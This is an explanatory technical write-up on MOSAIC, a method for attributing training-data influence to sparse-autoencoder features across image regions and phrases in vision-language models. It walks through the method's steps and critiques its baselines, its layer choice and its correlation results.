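Yu and colleagues derive their score from integrated gradients, with all features switched off as the baseline. This baseline is more natural than a black image, since zero here means the feature is absent. They replace the average derivative along the path with the derivative at its end, which saves computation but reintroduces the error in the last row. Averaging over even a few points on the path would reduce that error.

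Yu and colleagues tested the scores on small language models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. On science questions, switching off the 50 highest-ranked features in a Llama model changed 65% of its answers, and switching off 100 changed 96%. The token heatmaps are less direct because they multiply a feature's influence by its activation at each token, so a feature that fires on several correlated tokens marks them all. The researchers acknowledge this blurring, which is close to the problem they set out to solve.

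### How MOSAIC works

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues extended this approach to vision-language models with a method called MOSAIC. It scores features separately at every position in the sequence, including the image tokens. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Insert a shared autoencoder.** Fine-tune the model on a task, freeze it, and place one autoencoder at a middle layer for image and text tokens alike. It has 8,192 features, of which at most 128 are active at any position. Train it first only to reconstruct the activations.
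2. **Make the features compact.** Group neighbouring patches into regions, and penalise features that fire in many regions.
3. **Match features to phrases.** For each phrase in the text, find the region to which the frozen model pays most attention. Train the autoencoder to give the phrase and that region similar features, and to make the phrase's features differ from those of the other regions.
4. **Reduce overlap between features.** Penalise correlations between their activations.
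5. **Compute the influence.** Select candidate training examples by the dot product of their gradients with the test gradient, then compute their influence with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature.
6. **Split the influence.** Multiply each feature's activation at each position by the derivative of P with respect to that activation.

For each region, the penalty in step 2 uses the square root of the fraction of patches on which a feature fires. Suppose every region has four patches. A feature that fires on all four patches of one region gets a value of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. A feature that fires on one patch in each of four regions gets 0.5 four times. Both fire on four patches, but the values add up to 1 for the compact feature and 2 for the scattered one. A second term squares these sums, giving 1 and 4, so it penalizes scattering more strongly.

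Step 3 needs the dictionary from step 1 as a starting point. When Yao and colleagues trained with strong phrase matching from the beginning, 41% of the features never became active.

Step 5 uses EK-FAC in place of conjugate gradients on the Hessian, the solver that Yu and colleagues used. Yao and colleagues found that solver unstable on their models. The ten most influential examples after 10 solver steps had none in common with the ten after 160. They also tried a curvature estimate built from 32 examples. It gave very repeatable rankings but hardly changed the direction of the test gradient (the cosine was 0.987), so the result was little more than gradient similarity. Stable scores therefore don't show that the curvature estimate is useful.

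### From positions to phrases and regions

For training example i, position t and feature j, the score in step 6 is

A_itj = −r_itj · ∂Pᵢ/∂r_itj

Adding the scores over the image tokens in a region gives that region's score for the feature. Adding them over the words of a phrase gives the phrase's score, and adding them over all positions gives the feature's total for the training example. Here is an invented case for a feature that responds to bottles:

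| Position in the training example | Activation | Derivative of P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with the top of the bottle | 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Patch with the label of the bottle | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Patch of the table | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Word "bottle" | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

If the first two patches form a region, its score is −0.5. The word scores −0.6, and the feature's total is −1.1. All three are negative, so the feature helps this example lower the test loss. The patch showing the table has the largest derivative but scores zero because the feature is inactive there.

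These scores add up exactly within the split, but because of the approximation in the table of activations, the scores of all features may not sum to the example's influence.

As with token heatmaps, attention has already mixed information between positions by the middle layers, so the map shows where the finished model represents a bottle in the training image. That location is probably near the bottle but may not match its exact pixels.

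### Features that cover smaller regions

Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B with three tasks: captions for photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz), findings in chest X-rays (CheXpert), and questions about everyday images (GQA). Inserting the autoencoder changed task performance only slightly.

The features became much more compact. On the GQA questions with Qwen, the average share of an image's patches on which a feature fires fell from 0.688 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder to 0.120. Since step 2 trains for compactness, this confirms that the penalty works but doesn't show that the features are the right ones.

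A test on the VizWiz captions says more about their meaning. Yao and colleagues switched a feature off at its own patches and measured how much harder its associated word became to predict, compared with switching off a control feature. The table gives this effect as a share of the effect of removing all image features:

| Autoencoder (Qwen, VizWiz) | Share of patches covered | Effect on the associated word |
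|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.312 | 0.048 |
| With compactness only | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| With phrase matching only | 0.359 | 0.039 |
| Full method | 0.083 | 0.084 |

Compactness alone made the features smaller but less relevant to their words. Both parts together gave the best result on both measures.

### Switching features off

To test whether the influence scores find important features, Yao and colleagues ranked the features for each test question by their average score over the candidate training examples. On GQA with Gemma, switching off the 256 highest-ranked features changed 38.3% of the answers, while switching off the 256 most active features changed 8.3%. When they left only the top 64 features on, the model gave its original answer in 75.0% of cases with the influence ranking and 48.3% with the activation ranking.

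Activation is a weak baseline, though. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour need not have a larger effect when someone intervenes on it. A stronger baseline would rank features by activation times the derivative of the *test* loss, which requires no training examples. If that ranking did as well, the experiment would show that the features matter to the answer, but not where the model learned them.

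The Gemma result may also be independent of the image tokens at the layer tested. Attention passes information between positions through lists of numbers called keys and values, and Gemma-4-E2B's upper layers reuse the keys and values from lower layers. Yao and colleagues mention that this reuse kept them from testing individual patches at layer 19, where they placed the autoencoder. This is probably because text positions above that layer can only receive image information computed below it. Changing a feature at an image token in layer 19 would then have no effect on the answer, so the derivatives there would be zero, as would every patch and region score for Gemma.

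This would also explain why accuracy depended so heavily on where the autoencoder was inserted. Inserting it at layer 19 lowered Gemma's accuracy on GQA only from 59.1% to 58.7%, but at layer 12 accuracy fell to 33.2%, which is worse than before fine-tuning. At layer 12, errors in the reconstructed image tokens can still affect the answer. Yao and colleagues report the sharing only for Gemma, so the patch maps for Qwen should not have this problem.

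Even without such sharing, models stop using the image tokens at different depths. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the output of the larger Gemma 4 12B depended strongly on these tokens up to layer 22, while in Chameleon this dependence began to fade between layers 8 and 11. Before reading a patch map, an analyst should therefore check that changing the image tokens at the chosen layer changes the answer.

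### What happens when the image is missing

Yao and colleagues also removed the image from each test question and recomputed the influence scores. The rankings with and without the image had correlations of 0.543 to 0.795 for features and −0.797 to −0.564 for training examples. They conclude that the image changes which training examples support a prediction more than it changes the concepts involved.

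The paper's appendix suggests that the strongly negative correlation may arise because removing the image changed almost the entire selection of candidates. The overlap, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either, was only 0.021 to 0.145. Step 5 computes influence only for selected candidates, but the reported correlations cover every example in either selection. A strongly negative correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that the examples that mattered most with the image matter least without it.

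The paper doesn't specify what score an example gets when it is missing from one selection, but zero is the obvious choice. Suppose examples A and B are selected only with the image, with influences of 0.9 and 0.5, and C and D are selected only without it, with influences of 0.7 and 0.3. The scores are then (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3), and their rank correlation is −0.89. For large selections with nothing in common, the correlation approaches −6/7, or about −0.86. No example has reversed its role, so the negative value comes entirely from the zeros.

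A new calculation extends this to selections that overlap. It assumes that both selections have the same size, that missing examples score zero, and that the shared examples are spread evenly through both rankings. If J is the overlap and ρ is the correlation among the shared examples, the expected correlation is

[J(q²/4 + ρp²/12) − pq²/2] / (pq/4 + p³/12), where p = (1 + J)/2 and q = (1 − J)/2

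| Task and model | Overlap | Correlation among shared examples | Expected overall correlation | Reported overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | 0.18 | −0.75 | −0.76 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | 0.28 | −0.81 | −0.79 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | −0.06 | −0.76 | −0.77 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −0.61 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | 0.85 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

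The expected values are within 0.06 of the reported ones in all six cases. The negative correlations therefore almost certainly result from the changed selection, not a systematic reversal. Among the examples selected both times, the correlation is positive in five of the six cases.

Yao and colleagues similarly say that the main change is in which examples the method retrieves. It is less clear whether the new examples replaced the old ones in supporting the prediction, because the influence of unselected examples is unknown rather than zero. Scoring the examples from both selections under both conditions would settle this.

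The comparison with features is also uneven, because every feature in the fixed dictionary can get a score in both conditions, while most training examples get a score in only one. Some features may have large scores for nearly any question because they are often active. Correlating the feature rankings of two unrelated questions would show how much of the reported stability is specific to the question.

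### Attention, dictionaries and retraining

The method matches phrases to image regions using the model's own attention, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge may be noisy or incomplete. If the model attends to a wooden table while processing the word "medicine", training will push the word and the table towards the same features. A feature that fires on both a word and a region is therefore not independent evidence that the region shows what the word means.

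The explanation also depends on the dictionary. A different layer or number of features can change the attribution, and one feature may still mix several concepts even if its correlation with other features is low. In the VizWiz experiment, the share of feature pairs with a correlation below 0.1 rose from 20.8% in the original activations to 99.5% in the autoencoder. Yu and colleagues had reached 98.7% on a language model without penalizing correlation, so most of the effect probably comes from sparsity alone. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore assign the same influence to different concepts and regions.

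Like DualXDA, MOSAIC treats the lower layers as fixed. Its scores measure how fine-tuning examples affect the layers above the autoencoder, but not the influence of the images used to train the vision encoder.

None of the experiments retrained the model after removing a training example or a region of one. The retrieved examples often look relevant. For an X-ray with oedema (fluid in the lungs), the top training example came from a question about a different finding, but its report described congestion in the lungs' blood vessels. The connection is plausible, but only retraining could show whether the example affected the prediction. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights on models of about 2 billion parameters, so it should be feasible to repeat the fine-tuning without the top-ranked examples, and then again with the same number of random examples removed instead.
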